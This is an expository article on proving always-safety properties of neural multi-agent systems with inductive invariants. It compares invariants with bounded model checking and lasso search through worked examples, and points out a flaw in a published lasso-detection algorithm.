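# Inductive invariants for proving that neural multi-agent systems always stay safe in uncertain environments

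## Neural agents, uncertain environments and what "always" means

A multi-agent system is a group of decision-makers, called agents, that act in a shared environment, as aircraft do in one airspace or robots in one warehouse. In a neural multi-agent system, a trained neural network chooses each agent's actions. Safety-critical uses often require a guarantee with no time limit, such as that two aircraft never come closer than a set distance. Such a guarantee is an always-property, a claim that a condition holds at every step of every possible run. Testing cannot establish an always-property, because tests cover finitely many runs of finite length. Formal verification aims to prove it mathematically, and one standard tool for this is the inductive invariant, a set of states that contains every starting state and that no step can leave. If every state in the set is safe, the system always stays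 safe.

A safety proof has to cover the whole loop of agents and environment, not just single decisions, because a network's actions shape the inputs it will receive later. In *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies*, Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini (2026) call the analysis of one decision at a time "step-wise" and find it the most mature branch of the field. They also point out that a network can be robust at each step and still end in an unsafe state, because small errors add up over a long run.

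### The loop of agents and environment

The definition used here comes from Hosseini, Lomuscio and Paoletti (2025), in *LTL Verification of Memoryful Neural Agents*, who call their object a memoryful neural multi-agent system. It has an environment, whose state x is a list of real numbers (positions, speeds, angles), and s agents. Each agent i has a memory hᵢ, also a list of numbers. One step runs as follows:

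- Agent i receives an observation oᵢ(x), which may leave out part of the state.
- Its network rᵢ turns the observation and the memory into an action aᵢ and a new memory hᵢ′.
- The environment moves to some member of the set τ(x, a₁, …, aₛ).

The set in the last line allows the model to represent uncertainty. The environment is deterministic if τ always contains exactly one state, and non-deterministic if τ may contain several, or infinitely many, in which case the model does not determine which of them comes next. Hosseini and colleagues treat wind acting on a landing craft this way, among other cases.

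The networks come in two kinds. A feed-forward network passes its input through a series of layers, each of which multiplies the incoming numbers by fixed weights, adds constants and applies an activation function. The usual activation function in this literature is the rectified linear unit, ReLU(z) = max(0, z). Its graph consists of two straight pieces, so a network of ReLUs is piecewise linear, which means that its input space splits into finitely many regions and the output follows one linear formula in each. Solvers for linear constraints can therefore represent the network exactly. To make the environment suitable for these solvers too, Hosseini and colleagues assume that linear inequalities describe it, at least approximately. Dynamics with sines and cosines first need a piecewise-linear approximation, and the proof is then about that approximation.

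A feed-forward network gives the same output whenever it gets the same input. A recurrent network also carries numbers over from one step to the next. Akintunde, Kevorchian and colleagues (2019), in *Verification of RNN-Based Neural Agent-Environment Systems*, use an update that amounts to

h⟨t⟩ = ReLU(U h⟨t−1⟩ + W o⟨t⟩),

where o⟨t⟩ is the input at time t, and U and W are weights that training has fixed. The output depends on h⟨t⟩ and so on the whole history of inputs. That helps an agent with a partial view: from a single position reading it cannot tell how fast something is moving, but from two in a row it can.

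Feed-forward agents are a special case of the same definition, without memory. Hosseini and colleagues write the memory set of such an agent as empty. Strictly, it should contain one dummy value, because an empty set would leave no pairs of state and memory to reason about.

### Joint states, paths and the reachable set

A water tank with two agents shows why the memories matter. The target level is 5 metres. A filling agent without memory observes the level x and adds ReLU(5 − x), the shortfall. A draining agent works with a delay: it removes ReLU(h − 5), where h is the level it observed one step earlier, and then stores the present level. Rain and leaks change the level by w, which may be any number from −1 to 1. Altogether,

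x′ = x + ReLU(5 − x) − ReLU(h − 5) + w, and h′ = x.

Suppose the level is 7. If the stored reading is 6, the drain removes 1 and the next level lies between 5 and 7. If the stored reading is 7, the drain removes 2 and the next level lies between 4 and 6. Both situations can arise, so we need both the level x and the stored reading h to determine the possible next levels. In general, the joint state consists of the environment's state x and the memories h of all agents.

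The transition map e sends a joint state to all its possible successors:

e(x, h) = {(x′, h′) : x′ ∈ τ(x, a)},

where a and h′ are the actions and new memories that the networks compute from x and h. Only the environment branches, as the networks are ordinary functions. For a set C of joint states, e(C) collects the successors of all its members. A path is an infinite sequence of joint states that starts in an initial state and in which each state is a successor of the one before. (This presupposes that τ is never empty. Otherwise a run that got stuck would not count as a path, and a proof about all paths would pass over it.) The reachable set contains every joint state that occurs on some path. It is the union of Init, e(Init), e(e(Init)) and so on, where Init is the set of initial joint states.

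If the tank's level and stored reading both start at 5, the level lies between 4 and 6 after one step, but the disturbances +1, +1, −1, −1 take it from 5 to 6, 7, 5 and then 2. It can never go below 2 or above 7. To prove this, let u be the amount by which the level exceeds 5 (zero if it does not), and let v be the same excess for the stored reading. The next level is 5 + u − v + w, where w is the disturbance. After any step, the new level excess minus the new reading excess is max(−u, w − v), where u and v are the values before the step. This difference is at most 1, and it starts at 0, so the level never exceeds 5 + 1 + 1 = 7. Therefore v never exceeds 2, and the level never drops below 5 − 2 − 1 = 2. The argument covers infinitely many paths without following any of them, but it has to be stated in terms of pairs of level and reading.

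### Every outcome, or most outcomes

In a non-deterministic environment, an always-property requires every outcome to be safe, however odd the sequence of events that leads to it. The property must hold even if the worst member of τ occurs every time. Probabilistic verification instead aims to show that unsafe outcomes are rare, but nothing above assigns a probability to w.

The two can differ sharply. Suppose each w is an independent random draw, uniform between −1 and 1. The chance that the tank's level is below 2.1 at the fourth step is then about one in two million, which many engineers would accept. The always-property "the level is at least 2.1" is still false, because some path violates it. Over an infinite run, the level drops below 2.1 with probability one, because whenever three draws in a row fall below −0.5, the tank returns to a condition equivalent to its start and the same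 one-in-two-million chance applies again.

Much current work is probabilistic. For example, *Probabilistic Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks for Single and Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports violation percentages for recurrent agents, including pairs that must push a box together. These percentages can be read as the likelihood of undesired behaviour when an agent reaches a given state after an arbitrary feasible history. The survey *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026) treats safety as entirely probabilistic for agents built on large language models, whose outputs are random.

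In *Verification of Robust Multi-Agent Systems*, however, Berthon and Katoen (2026) note that transition probabilities are often only estimates from data, and they study strategies that must still work when the estimates are wrong. A non-deterministic model doesn't need these estimates, but its designer must decide how large to make τ. If the tank's designer allows for disturbances up to 1 and a storm brings 1.5, the proof no longer applies. A designer who allows for 3 as a precaution may find that no useful property holds.

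### Temporal operators

Always-properties are one kind of property that can be written in linear temporal logic, a language for describing how conditions change along a path. In the version Hosseini and colleagues use, the basic conditions are linear inequalities on the environment's state, such as x ≤ 7. "And", "or" and "not" combine these conditions, and five operators specify when they hold.

| Operator | Meaning | Everyday example |
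|---|---|---|
| ○φ (next) | φ holds one step from now | After this stop, the next one is the station |
| □φ (always) | φ holds now and at every later step | The lift never moves with its doors open |
| ◇φ (eventually) | φ holds now or at some later step | The parcel arrives one day |
| ψ U φ (until) | φ holds at some point, and ψ holds at every step before it | The kettle stays on until the water boils, and the water does boil |
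| ψ R φ (release) | φ holds up to and including the first moment ψ holds; if ψ never holds, φ holds for ever | The oven door stays locked up to and including the moment the cleaning cycle ends, and for good if it never ends |

A formula is bounded if it limits the number of steps. For example, "the parcel arrives within three days" is a bounded version of "eventually", and we can write it using "or" and repeated "next". No finite combination of this kind can replace □.

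A system S satisfies a formula φ, written S ⊨ φ, if φ holds on every path that starts in an initial state. A system may therefore satisfy neither a formula nor its negation. For example, □(x ≥ 4) is true on the path where the tank is undisturbed and stays at 5, but false on the path where the level drops to 2, so the tank satisfies neither □(x ≥ 4) nor its negation. The undisturbed path also prevents the tank from satisfying ◇(x < 2.1), even though the level would fall below 2.1 with probability one if the disturbances were drawn at random.

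### Sound and complete methods

A verification method is sound if every property it proves is true, and complete if it can prove every true property. Soundness is essential for safety because an unsound method may certify a dangerous system. An incomplete method wastes some effort and leaves some safe systems uncertified.

Many fast methods are sound but incomplete because they compute an over-approximation, a set that contains all the true states and possibly others. Interval arithmetic, for example, tracks only the lowest and highest values of each quantity. For the tank, it correctly gives a level between 4 and 7 and a stored reading between 4 and 6 after two steps. But in the third step it also includes level 7 with reading 5, a pair that never occurs, so it gives a maximum level of 8 when the true maximum is 7. The method cannot prove x ≤ 7, but it has not refuted it either, so the correct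 answer is "unknown".

Mixed-integer linear programming (MILP), optimisation under linear constraints with some whole-number variables, can encode a fixed number of steps exactly. Hosseini and colleagues use this encoding to get a sound and complete method for bounded formulas, but it needs much more computation. Unbounded formulas are undecidable in general, so no algorithm can decide all of them. The same paper uses "complete" in a second sense, for a search procedure whose answer "false" is always right. This property is soundness for refutations, and the procedure may still miss violations.

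### How the approach developed

Akintunde, Lomuscio and colleagues (2018) began this line of work with *Reachability Analysis for Neural Agent-Environment Systems*, in which they examined whether a single feed-forward agent, which has no memory, could reach an unwanted state in a deterministic environment. In 2019 Akintunde and colleagues checked properties of a single recurrent agent, also in a deterministic environment, up to a fixed number of steps. They "unrolled" the recurrent network into an equivalent feed-forward one with extra layers for each step, so checking more steps requires a larger network.

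Akintunde, Botoeva and colleagues (2020) introduced non-deterministic environments in *Formal Verification of Neural Agents in Non-deterministic Environments*, again for a single agent without memory and for bounded properties. A journal version by Akintunde, Botoeva and colleagues (2021) followed under the same title. A separate branch of this work covers several agents. In *Verifying Strategic Abilities of Neural-symbolic Multi-agent Systems*, Akintunde, Botoeva and colleagues (2020) gave each agent a feed-forward network for perception and conventional control logic for choosing actions, and asked what groups of agents can bring about within a bounded number of steps. *Formal Verification of Parameterised Neural-symbolic Multi-agent Systems* (2024) extends this branch by reducing its verification problems to ones with a bounded number of agents.

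*Bounded and Unbounded Verification of RNN-Based Agents in Non-deterministic Environments* (Hosseini and Lomuscio, 2023) removed the time limit for a single recurrent agent. The three-page abstract gives the first sound algorithm for verifying that a property of such a system always holds, but it reports no experiments. Hosseini and colleagues (2025) then combined earlier lines of work in a framework for several agents, each with memory, in a non-deterministic environment that they observe only in part. The framework accepts any formula of linear temporal logic, but it may return "unknown" for unbounded ones.

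## The proof rule and the choice of the invariant's formula

To prove that a condition φ holds at every step of every path, Hosseini and colleagues look for a set I of joint states that meets three conditions:

- Inclusion: Init ⊆ I, so every initial state belongs to I.
- Closure: e(I) ⊆ I, so every step that starts in I also ends in I.
- Entailment: every state in I satisfies φ.

Inclusion and closure make I an inductive invariant, and entailment lets us use it to prove φ. Since φ restricts only x, we can check entailment by looking at the values of x that occur in I and ignoring the memories. For now, φ is a condition on a single state, such as x ≤ 7, with no temporal operators. The literature on hardware and software often uses other names for the conditions. *IC3* (Somenzi and Bradley, 2011), for instance, calls inclusion "initiation" and closure "consecution".

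### Why the conditions are enough

The proof is by induction on the steps of an arbitrary path s₀, s₁, s₂, … of joint states. The first state s₀ is an initial state, so it lies in I by inclusion. If sₜ lies in I, then its successor sₜ₊₁ belongs to e(I), and therefore to I by closure. Hence every state of the path lies in I and, by entailment, satisfies φ. Since the path was arbitrary, the system satisfies □φ.

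The uncertainty of the environment matters only in the step from sₜ to sₜ₊₁. The argument uses only the fact that sₜ₊₁ is a successor of sₜ, and e(I) contains every successor of every state in I under every member of τ. The argument therefore holds whichever successor occurs, even if the sequence of outcomes follows a pattern, depends on the whole history or is the worst one for the agents. A path involves infinitely many outcomes, but we can consider them one at a time, because each step leaves the system in I, where the same closure condition applies.

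### The same conditions as formulas

A solver needs the conditions as formulas. Let Init(x, h), I(x, h) and φ(x) be formulas that are true of exactly the states in question, and let primes mark the values one step later. The formula Next(x, h, x′, h′) is true if (x′, h′) is a successor of (x, h). With ∧ for "and" and ⇒ for "implies", the conditions become

Init(x, h) ⇒ I(x, h),

I(x, h) ∧ Next(x, h, x′, h′) ⇒ I(x′, h′),

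I(x, h) ⇒ φ(x),

and each must hold for all values of its variables.

Zhou and Tripakis (2023), in *Compositional Inductive Invariant Based Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems*, use this form for a single feed-forward network in an environment that may be non-deterministic. They write Next as the conjunction of a formula for the controller, a = f(x), and a formula for the environment, which relates x, a and x′. Agents with memory only add the variables h and h′. Uncertainty needs no special treatment, because x′ is a separate variable and the closure formula must hold for every value of x′ that Next permits.

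A solver tests whether I is closed by searching for a state in I with a successor outside I. If none exists, I is closed. If one exists, it is called a "counterexample to induction". When Next contains a neural network, this search can require a lot of computation, and much of the research on the subject is about reducing it.

Control theorists use the same rule but call the invariant a "forward-invariant set". Song, Wang and Yang (2026), in *Toward AI Trustworthiness*, look for such a set in a system whose controller is a neural network. They treat the controller and the machine it controls as one function S from the present state to the next, and test whether S(X) ⊆ X for a set X that contains no unsafe state. Unlike Hosseini and colleagues, they do not begin with a fixed set of initial states. Their guarantee covers every run that starts in X, so a user with particular starting conditions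 still has to check that X contains them.

### Example A: two agents without memory

Example A is a small system made up for illustration. Its state is a single number x, which starts somewhere in [−1, 1]. Two agents without memory observe x and output

a₁ = ReLU(x) and a₂ = ReLU(−x).

The environment then moves to

x′ = x − 0.5a₁ + 0.5a₂ + w,

where w may be any number in [−1, 1]. Agent 1 pushes x down when it is positive, and agent 2 pushes it up when it is negative. Since ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x) = x, the step simplifies to x′ = 0.5x + w. As a formula, Next is just |x′ − 0.5x| ≤ 1, and w has disappeared.

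We want to prove that |x| ≤ 2 always holds, using the invariant I = [−2, 2]. Inclusion holds because [−1, 1] is part of [−2, 2]. Closure holds because, for any x between −2 and 2, 0.5x lies between −1 and 1, and adding w gives a number between −2 and 2. Entailment holds because I and the property describe the same set.

Other intervals fail in different ways:

| Candidate | Inclusion | Closure | Entailment (x between −2 and 2) |
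|---|---|---|---|
| [−0.5, 0.5] | fails | fails: 0.5 can lead to 1.25 | holds |
| [−1.5, 1.5] | holds | fails: 1.5 can lead to 1.75 | holds |
| [−2, 2] | holds | holds | holds |
| [−3, 3] | holds | holds: no step goes beyond 2.5 | fails |

In general, [−c, c] is closed exactly when 0.5c + 1 ≤ c, which means c ≥ 2. For the property |x| ≤ 2, only c = 2 works, but for the weaker property |x| ≤ 3, any c from 2 to 3 works. The disturbance makes a larger invariant necessary, since even [−1, 1] would be closed if w were always 0.

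### Example B: one agent gains a memory

Example B, also made up, gives agent 1 a memory h, which can take values from 0 to 10 and starts in [0, 0.5]. The agent now outputs a₁ = ReLU(x) − 2h and updates its memory to h′ = ReLU(0.5h). Everything else stays as in example A, so the step becomes

x′ = 0.5x + h + w, and h′ = 0.5h.

This system always satisfies |x| ≤ 3. The highest values of x occur when x starts at 1, h starts at 0.5 and w is 1 at every step. In that case, x takes the values 2, 2.25, 2.25 and 2.1875, then declines slowly towards 2. The value of x never falls to −2.

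The property itself cannot serve as the invariant, because the set of all joint states with |x| ≤ 3 and 0 ≤ h ≤ 10 is not closed. From x = 3 and h = 10, the next x lies between 10.5 and 12.5. Adding the condition 0 ≤ h ≤ 0.5 makes the set closed, because |x′| is then at most 1.5 + 0.5 + 1 = 3 and h′ lies between 0 and 0.25. This smaller set also contains every initial state, and all its states satisfy |x| ≤ 3, so the property holds.

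A formula in x alone could not have done this, because it would place no limit on h. The set would then contain the state x = 0, h = 10, whose successors all have x ≥ 9. The invariant's formula therefore has to include the memory, even though the property does not. Hosseini and colleagues include the memories in their invariants but leave them out of their specifications, because they are not interested in the memories as such.

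The same thing happens in ordinary programs. Bradley (2012), in *Understanding IC3*, considers a loop with two variables that both start at 1. Each round replaces x by x + 1 and y by y + x, using the old values on the right. Although y never drops below 1, the condition y ≥ 1 is not closed, since x = −1 and y = 1 would lead to y = 0. Adding x ≥ 0 makes it closed. Bradley quotes two strategies from a textbook by Zohar Manna and Amir Pnueli. One is to replace the property with a single stronger condition. The other, which they recommend where it works, is to prove a helpful fact first and then use it to prove the property. The second strategy works in Example B because the memory h halves at every step regardless of x, so we can prove 0 ≤ h ≤ 0.5 on its own and then use it to prove |x| ≤ 3.

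Proving an invariant one condition at a time does not always work. In a variant of Bradley's loop, each round replaces x by x + y and y by y + x. Neither x ≥ 0 nor y ≥ 1 is closed on its own, because the other variable could be negative, but the two conditions together are closed. Recurrent agents often have the same problem, because they compute their new memory from what they observe. A bound on the memory then depends on a bound on the environment's state, and vice versa. The same can happen between memory units inside one network. Jacoby, Barrett and Katz (2020), in *Verifying Recurrent Neural Networks using Invariant Inference*, point out that loosening the bound on one memory unit can invalidate the proof of the bound on another, which makes it hard to adjust the bounds one by one.

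### Strengthening a candidate

Adding 0 ≤ h ≤ 0.5 in example B strengthens the formula, so fewer states satisfy it. Weakening a formula enlarges the set of states that satisfy it. Somenzi and Bradley write that outside a classroom, a proof with the unmodified property is bound to fail, and they describe the development of safety model checking as essentially the study of what to do when it fails.

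A set fails entailment if it is so large that it contains states that violate φ, and it fails inclusion or closure if it is so small that it leaves out an initial state or some step leads out of it. Shrinking a set can only help entailment and can only hurt inclusion. It can help or hurt closure, because it leaves fewer states whose steps must be checked but also fewer states where those steps may end. In example A, shrinking [−2, 2] to [−1.5, 1.5] breaks closure, whereas in example B, shrinking the range of h from [0, 10] to [0, 0.5] establishes it. The bound of 0.5 has no margin in either direction. If we keep |x| ≤ 3 and allow h up to 1, x can go from 3 to 3.5, and if we allow h only up to 0.4, the set excludes some initial states.

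Jacoby and colleagues treat a similar case with a small recurrent network. The network has a single memory unit, whose value m is 0 at step t = 1. At each step it receives an input z between −3 and 3 and computes ReLU(m + z), which is both the output and the next value of m. They want to show that the output stays below 16 for five steps. Their candidate invariants have the form m ≤ α(t − 1), which treats the step number t as part of the state. Closure requires α(t − 1) + 3 ≤ αt, hence α ≥ 3. Entailment requires 4α + 3, the largest output the invariant allows at step 5, to be below 16, hence α < 3.25. They use α = 3. Their search algorithm raises α when closure fails and lowers it when closure holds but the property does not follow.

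A bound that grows with t is suitable here because the property has a deadline. Such a bound cannot prove that the output stays below 16 forever, but that is false for this network anyway, because the output grows by 3 at every step if the input is always 3.

### Why a failed candidate does not refute the property

When closure fails, the solver returns a state in I with a successor outside I. In example A, the candidate [−1.5, 1.5] fails because 1.5 can lead to 1.75. The system can reach 1.5, from x = 1 with w = 1, so the set has to grow. In example B, the candidate |x| ≤ 3 fails at x = 3 and h = 10. The system can never be in that state, because h starts at 0.5 or less and only shrinks, so the candidate should exclude it. Both properties are true, so the failures show only that these candidates are not inductive.

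This is expected because Init does not appear in the closure condition. If we change example B so that h may start anywhere in [0, 10], the candidate |x| ≤ 3 fails closure at exactly the same states as before. But the property is now false, because from x = 1 and h = 10 the next x is at least 9.5. We therefore can't tell from this failed check alone whether the property is true.

To refute □φ, we need a path from an initial state to a state that violates φ. A failed closure check gives the last step of such a path if the candidate is φ itself and the system can reach the state where that step begins. Somenzi and Bradley use the contrapositive, that if the property holds, every counterexample to its induction must be unreachable. If the candidate is smaller than φ, even a reachable counterexample does not by itself refute the property, as [−1.5, 1.5] shows.

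*Ivy* (Padon, McMillan and colleagues, 2016) presents a verification tool built around this distinction. One of its examples is a protocol for electing a leader among computers in a ring. Each computer has a unique number, which it sends to its neighbour. A computer passes on only numbers higher than its own, and one that receives its own number back declares itself leader. There should never be two leaders, but this property is not closed. In one state that satisfies it, computer 1 is already leader and computer 2's higher number is about to arrive back at computer 2. One step later there are two leaders. The protocol can never reach this state, however, because computer 2 would have stopped computer 1's number on its way round.

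When a check fails, Ivy displays a state like this one and the user has to judge what it means. If it reveals a real error, the user corrects the model or the property. If one of the conditions in the candidate is wrong, the user drops it, which weakens the candidate. If the state is unreachable, the user adds a condition that excludes it, preferably along with many similar states, since excluding states one at a time may never end. For the leader protocol this took three additions:

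- A computer cannot be leader if another has a higher number.
- A computer's own number cannot be about to arrive back at it if another has a higher number.
- No number has got past a computer with a higher one.

Two of these conditions concern messages in transit, which do not appear in the property about leaders, just as the memory h does not appear in |x| ≤ 3.

An automatic method without such a user often cannot settle the question. Jacoby and colleagues ran 2,850 queries to check whether tiny changes to a voice recording could make a recurrent network rank the second most likely speaker first. Their tool proved 1,919 cases safe. They count the other 931 as inconclusive because they could not tell whether the network was vulnerable or the invariants were too simple.

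In a non-deterministic environment, even refuting the candidate can be difficult. I is not closed if any state in it has a possible successor outside I, but Zhou and Tripakis's algorithm reports a failure only if it finds a group of states in I whose successors all lie outside I. Example A has no such state in [−1.5, 1.5], because w may be 0, and the successor 0.5x then lies inside the interval. The algorithm could neither prove nor refute this candidate, and would keep splitting the interval into smaller pieces. Zhou and Tripakis acknowledge that the algorithm may not terminate, although it did in all their experiments, some of which had non-deterministic environments.

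### Why a suitable set always exists

If an always-property □φ is true, the reachable set R is an inductive invariant that proves it. R contains the initial states, so inclusion holds. R is closed because each successor of a state on some path is also on a path, one that follows the first path up to that state, steps to the successor and continues in any way. Every state on every path satisfies φ, so entailment holds. Therefore □φ is true if and only if some inductive invariant entails φ.

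R is also the smallest inductive invariant, since the induction proof above shows that every inductive invariant contains all reachable states. The largest one that guarantees φ, as Somenzi and Bradley note, is the set of all states from which no path leads to a violation of φ. In example A, x can get as high as 1, 1.5, 1.75 and so on but never reaches 2, so R consists of all x with |x| < 2. For the property |x| ≤ 3, the largest suitable invariant is [−3, 3]. We can choose any closed set between the two, and a good choice is one with a simple formula.

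There may be no simple formula, however. Padon, Immerman and colleagues (2016), in *Decidability of Inferring Inductive Invariants*, study the search for invariants in a restricted language, and stress that a safe system may have no inductive invariant in that language that proves its safety. The water tank with the delayed drain is an example. Suppose we allow only separate bounds on the level x and the stored reading h. Any such set that contains the start, x = h = 5, and has b as its highest level also contains the state x = b, h = 5. In that state the drain removes nothing and the next level can be b + 1. So no finite b gives a closed set, although the level never exceeds 7. What is missing is a condition that links the two variables:

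ReLU(x − 5) − ReLU(h − 5) ≤ 1.

This condition, together with 2 ≤ x ≤ 7 and 2 ≤ h ≤ 7, describes a closed set. The earlier proof for the tank relied on the same inequality.

A more precise property can also call for a more complicated formula. In example B, x never exceeds 2.25, but separate bounds on x and h cannot prove any upper limit below 3. The set has to include h = 0.5, and then a bound x ≤ b is closed only if 0.5b + 1.5 ≤ b. To prove x ≤ 2.25 we can use the following conditions together with 0 ≤ h ≤ 0.5:

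- x ≤ 2.25
- x + 2h ≤ 2.5
- x + 4h ≤ 3
- x + 6h ≤ 4

Each inequality except the last holds after a step because the one below it held before the step. For example, x′ is at most 0.5x + h + 1, and this is at most 2.25 if x + 2h ≤ 2.5. For the last inequality to hold after a step, we need x + 8h ≤ 6 before the step, which follows from x + 6h ≤ 4 and h ≤ 0.5.

Some true always-properties of piecewise-linear systems have invariants, but none that can be written as a finite combination of linear inequalities with rational coefficients, joined by "and" and "or". If every true always-property had an invariant of this kind, we could decide any always-property by running two searches side by side, one through longer and longer formulas for an invariant and one through longer and longer paths for a violation. One of them would eventually succeed. This is impossible, because no procedure can decide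 all always-properties of piecewise-linear systems.

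## Why searching through paths cannot prove an always-property

Looking for a violation is usually easier than looking for an invariant. The search needs no candidate set and follows paths from the initial states until one reaches a state that breaks φ. It can refute an always-property, but it can prove one only in special cases, such as systems with finitely many states.

The difference comes from the quantifiers. The claim S ⊨ □φ is that

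for every path s₀, s₁, s₂, … and every step t, the state sₜ satisfies φ,

and its negation is that

for some path and some step t, the state sₜ violates φ.

One path that violates an always-property at step t is enough to disprove it, and only the path's first t + 1 states matter, because nothing later can undo the violation. To prove the property, we have to cover every path. Each path is infinitely long, and there are usually infinitely many of them. In example A, where x′ = 0.5x + w, a single state has a different successor for each w between −1 and 1.

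### Bounded model checking

Bounded model checking copes with the number of paths by treating all of them at once, but only up to a fixed length. Biere, Cimatti and colleagues (2003), in *Bounded Model Checking*, survey the method, which dates from 1999. For a depth k, a solver receives the formula

Init(s₀) ∧ Next(s₀, s₁) ∧ … ∧ Next(sₖ₋₁, sₖ) ∧ ¬φ(sₖ),

where ¬ means "not", and looks for values that make it true. If it finds some, they spell out a path that violates φ at step k. If there are none, no path violates φ at step k, whatever the environment does. The user then raises k by one and repeats the check. Tripakis (2019), in *Bounded Model Checking*, writes this as a loop that runs from k = 0 to some limit n. If the loop finds no violation, it prints "Bad state unreachable up to n steps", which is exactly what it has shown.

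In example A, each step halves the largest possible value of |x| and adds 1. This value starts at 1, so after t steps it is

2 − 2^(−t).

The property |x| ≤ 2 therefore passes the check at every depth. But checking a thousand depths proves only that the property holds for a thousand steps, not that it holds at the next step.

The false property |x| ≤ 1.99 also passes at depths 0 to 6, but it fails at depth 7, where x can reach about 1.992. In general, the property |x| ≤ 2 − 2^(−k) passes every check up to depth k and fails at depth k + 1. A run of passes, however long, therefore doesn't show whether a property is true.

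We know that |x| ≤ 2 passes at every depth because the formula 2 − 2^(−t) holds for all t by induction. The depth checks alone don't prove this. The closure check on [−2, 2] from the previous section is enough to prove the property without the formula, and this single check replaces an endless series of depth checks.

For some systems we can calculate in advance how deep to search, but no general method exists. Hosseini and colleagues prove that an algorithm can decide every bounded formula for their piecewise-linear systems. If another algorithm could compute, for each system and property, a depth by which any violation must have appeared, we could decide every always-property by checking up to that depth. But as noted in the previous section, no algorithm can decide every always-property.

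### Finite systems and real bugs

In a system with finitely many states, exhaustive search can prove an always-property. Biere and colleagues give the example of two processes that share a resource. Each process is either outside its critical section (0) or inside it (1), and only a process inside may use the resource. The system starts in state 00 and can move to 01 or 10, each of which leads only back to 00. A search finds 00, then 01 and 10, and then nothing new. State 11 is therefore unreachable, so the two processes never use the resource at the same time. If a faulty design also allows a step from 10 to 11, the search returns the path 00, 10, 11, which shows the designer where the fault is.

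Bounded checks can give the same kind of proof if they go deep enough. The shortest path to a bad state never visits a state twice, so in a system with N states it has at most N − 1 steps. Biere and colleagues use the term "completeness threshold" for a depth known to be sufficient. But N can be enormous even for a small design. The number of components in an n-bit counter is roughly proportional to n, but the counter has 2ⁿ states, or about 18 billion billion for 64 bits. In the experiments that Biere and colleagues survey, bounded checks did better than the older symbolic methods only at small depths, typically up to 60 or 80 steps. They conclude that in most realistic cases bounded checks cannot prove the absence of errors.

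In Example A, the search never runs out of new states. Values just above 1.5 first occur at step 2, values just above 1.75 at step 3, and so on. The same can happen in any system with real-valued states, which includes nearly all systems with neural agents.

Few methods, however, are better than path search at finding errors. If a tester draws the starting point and every disturbance uniformly at random from their ranges, the chance that a seven-step run violates the false property |x| ≤ 1.99 in example A is less than one in ten billion billion. A bounded check at depth 7 finds the violation directly, with x starting at 1 and w equal to 1 at every step.

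Industry adopted bounded model checking quickly for this reason. Biere and colleagues report that an Intel study found it had advantages in capacity and productivity on typical designs from the Pentium 4 processor, and that most of the relevant companies took it up within three years of its introduction. They describe it as a complement to other techniques. The method won the 2018 Computer Aided Verification Award. The award citation, reproduced in TU Graz's lecture slides *Bounded Model Checking* (2024), credits it with increasing the capabilities of model checkers "by orders of magnitude".

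### Lasso search

A finite path alone cannot refute some claims, such as ◇φ ("eventually φ"), which means that every path satisfies φ at some step. Refuting ◇φ requires an infinite path that avoids φ at every step.

A lasso is a finite description of an infinite path. It runs from an initial state to some joint state and later returns to that joint state. The system can then repeat the loop forever, because its possible successors depend only on the joint state and the environment may behave the same way each time. If no state on the lasso satisfies φ, then some path avoids φ forever and ◇φ is false.

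The memories must also return to their earlier values, so a repeated level alone does not make a loop in the water tank. The simplest lasso there is the undisturbed path, on which the level and the stored reading both stay at 5. The same path refuted ◇(x < 2.1) earlier.

A lasso can also prove an always-property if the system has only one path. Suppose the tank starts with level and reading at 5 and the disturbance w is always 0. After one step the system is back where it began, so we have seen every state that will occur. If those states satisfy φ, then □φ is true. The same reasoning works for any system with one initial state and no non-determinism, if its path eventually returns to an earlier state.

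Now let w vary between −1 and 1 again. The lasso at level 5 still exists, and every state on it satisfies x ≥ 4. But □(x ≥ 4) is false, because the lasso only describes what happens if w stays at 0, and other disturbances take the level down to 2. Hosseini and colleagues say they turned to invariants because a lasso shows that a certain kind of path exists, whereas an always-property concerns all paths.

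Having several initial states causes the same difficulty, even in a deterministic environment, because a lasso from one initial state does not show whether paths from the others stay safe. We could look for a lasso from each state on a short list, but not from every state in an interval, which is what most control problems have.

A path may also never repeat a state. If x starts at 1 and halves at every step, it takes the values 1, 0.5, 0.25 and so on, and never returns to an earlier one. Lasso search can't prove |x| ≤ 1 for this system, although a single closure check on [−1, 1] can. Lasso search can also fail to refute a false claim. If x starts at 0 and grows by 1 at every step, the claim that it eventually satisfies x ≤ −1 is false, but there is no lasso to show it. Finite systems have no such paths, since every infinite path in them must visit some state twice.

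### The overlap test in Algorithm 3

Hosseini and colleagues set out lasso search for ◇φ as their Algorithm 3. It takes a system, a goal φ and a maximum depth k, and works with sets of joint states:

1. Let P₀ be the set of initial joint states that do not satisfy φ.
2. For t = 1, 2, …, k, compute all successors of the states in Pₜ₋₁ and keep those that do not satisfy φ. This gives Pₜ.
3. After computing each Pₜ, compare it with all the earlier sets P₀, …, Pₜ₋₁. If it has a state in common with any of them, return "False", meaning that ◇φ is false.
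4. If no overlap appears up to depth k, return "Unknown".

Each Pₜ contains the states that a path can reach at step t without having met the goal. The test in step 3 is meant to detect a path that returns to an earlier state, but it can succeed even when no such path exists.

Take the system x′ = x + 1 with initial states 0 and 1 and the goal x ≥ 5. It has no uncertainty and no memory. The first two sets are

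P₀ = {0, 1} and P₁ = {1, 2}.

P₀ and P₁ both contain the state 1, so the algorithm returns "False" at t = 1. But 1 is in P₀ because one path starts there, and in P₁ because another path reaches it from 0. Neither path repeats a state, since x always increases. The path from 0 reaches the goal after five steps and the path from 1 after four, so ◇(x ≥ 5) is true and the algorithm's answer is wrong.

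The error can also occur with a single initial state if the environment is nondeterministic. Suppose x starts at 0 and grows by either 1 or 2 at each step. Then P₁ = {1, 2} and P₂ = {2, 3, 4}, which overlap at 2. Again, every path reaches 5, and no path repeats a state.

Hosseini and colleagues argue that "False" is always a correct answer. They take a state that lies in both Pₜ and an earlier set, and conclude that a single path passes through it at both times. But membership in the two sets shows only that one path reaches the state at the earlier time and that one, possibly different, reaches it at the later time. The argument works if there is one initial state and no non-determinism, because each set then contains at most one state and all of these states lie on the same path.

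Their definition of a lasso, on the other hand, is correct, since it requires equality of two states on one path. The algorithm should impose the same condition. For each depth t, the solver should look for states s₀, …, sₜ such that

- s₀ is an initial state and each later state is a successor of the one before,
- none of the states satisfies φ, and
- sₜ = sⱼ for some j < t.

In the system x′ = x + 1, the last condition would require s₀ + t = s₀ + j, which is impossible for j < t, so the search returns "Unknown" at every depth. A bounded check can prove ◇(x ≥ 5) by showing that every path reaches x ≥ 5 within five steps.

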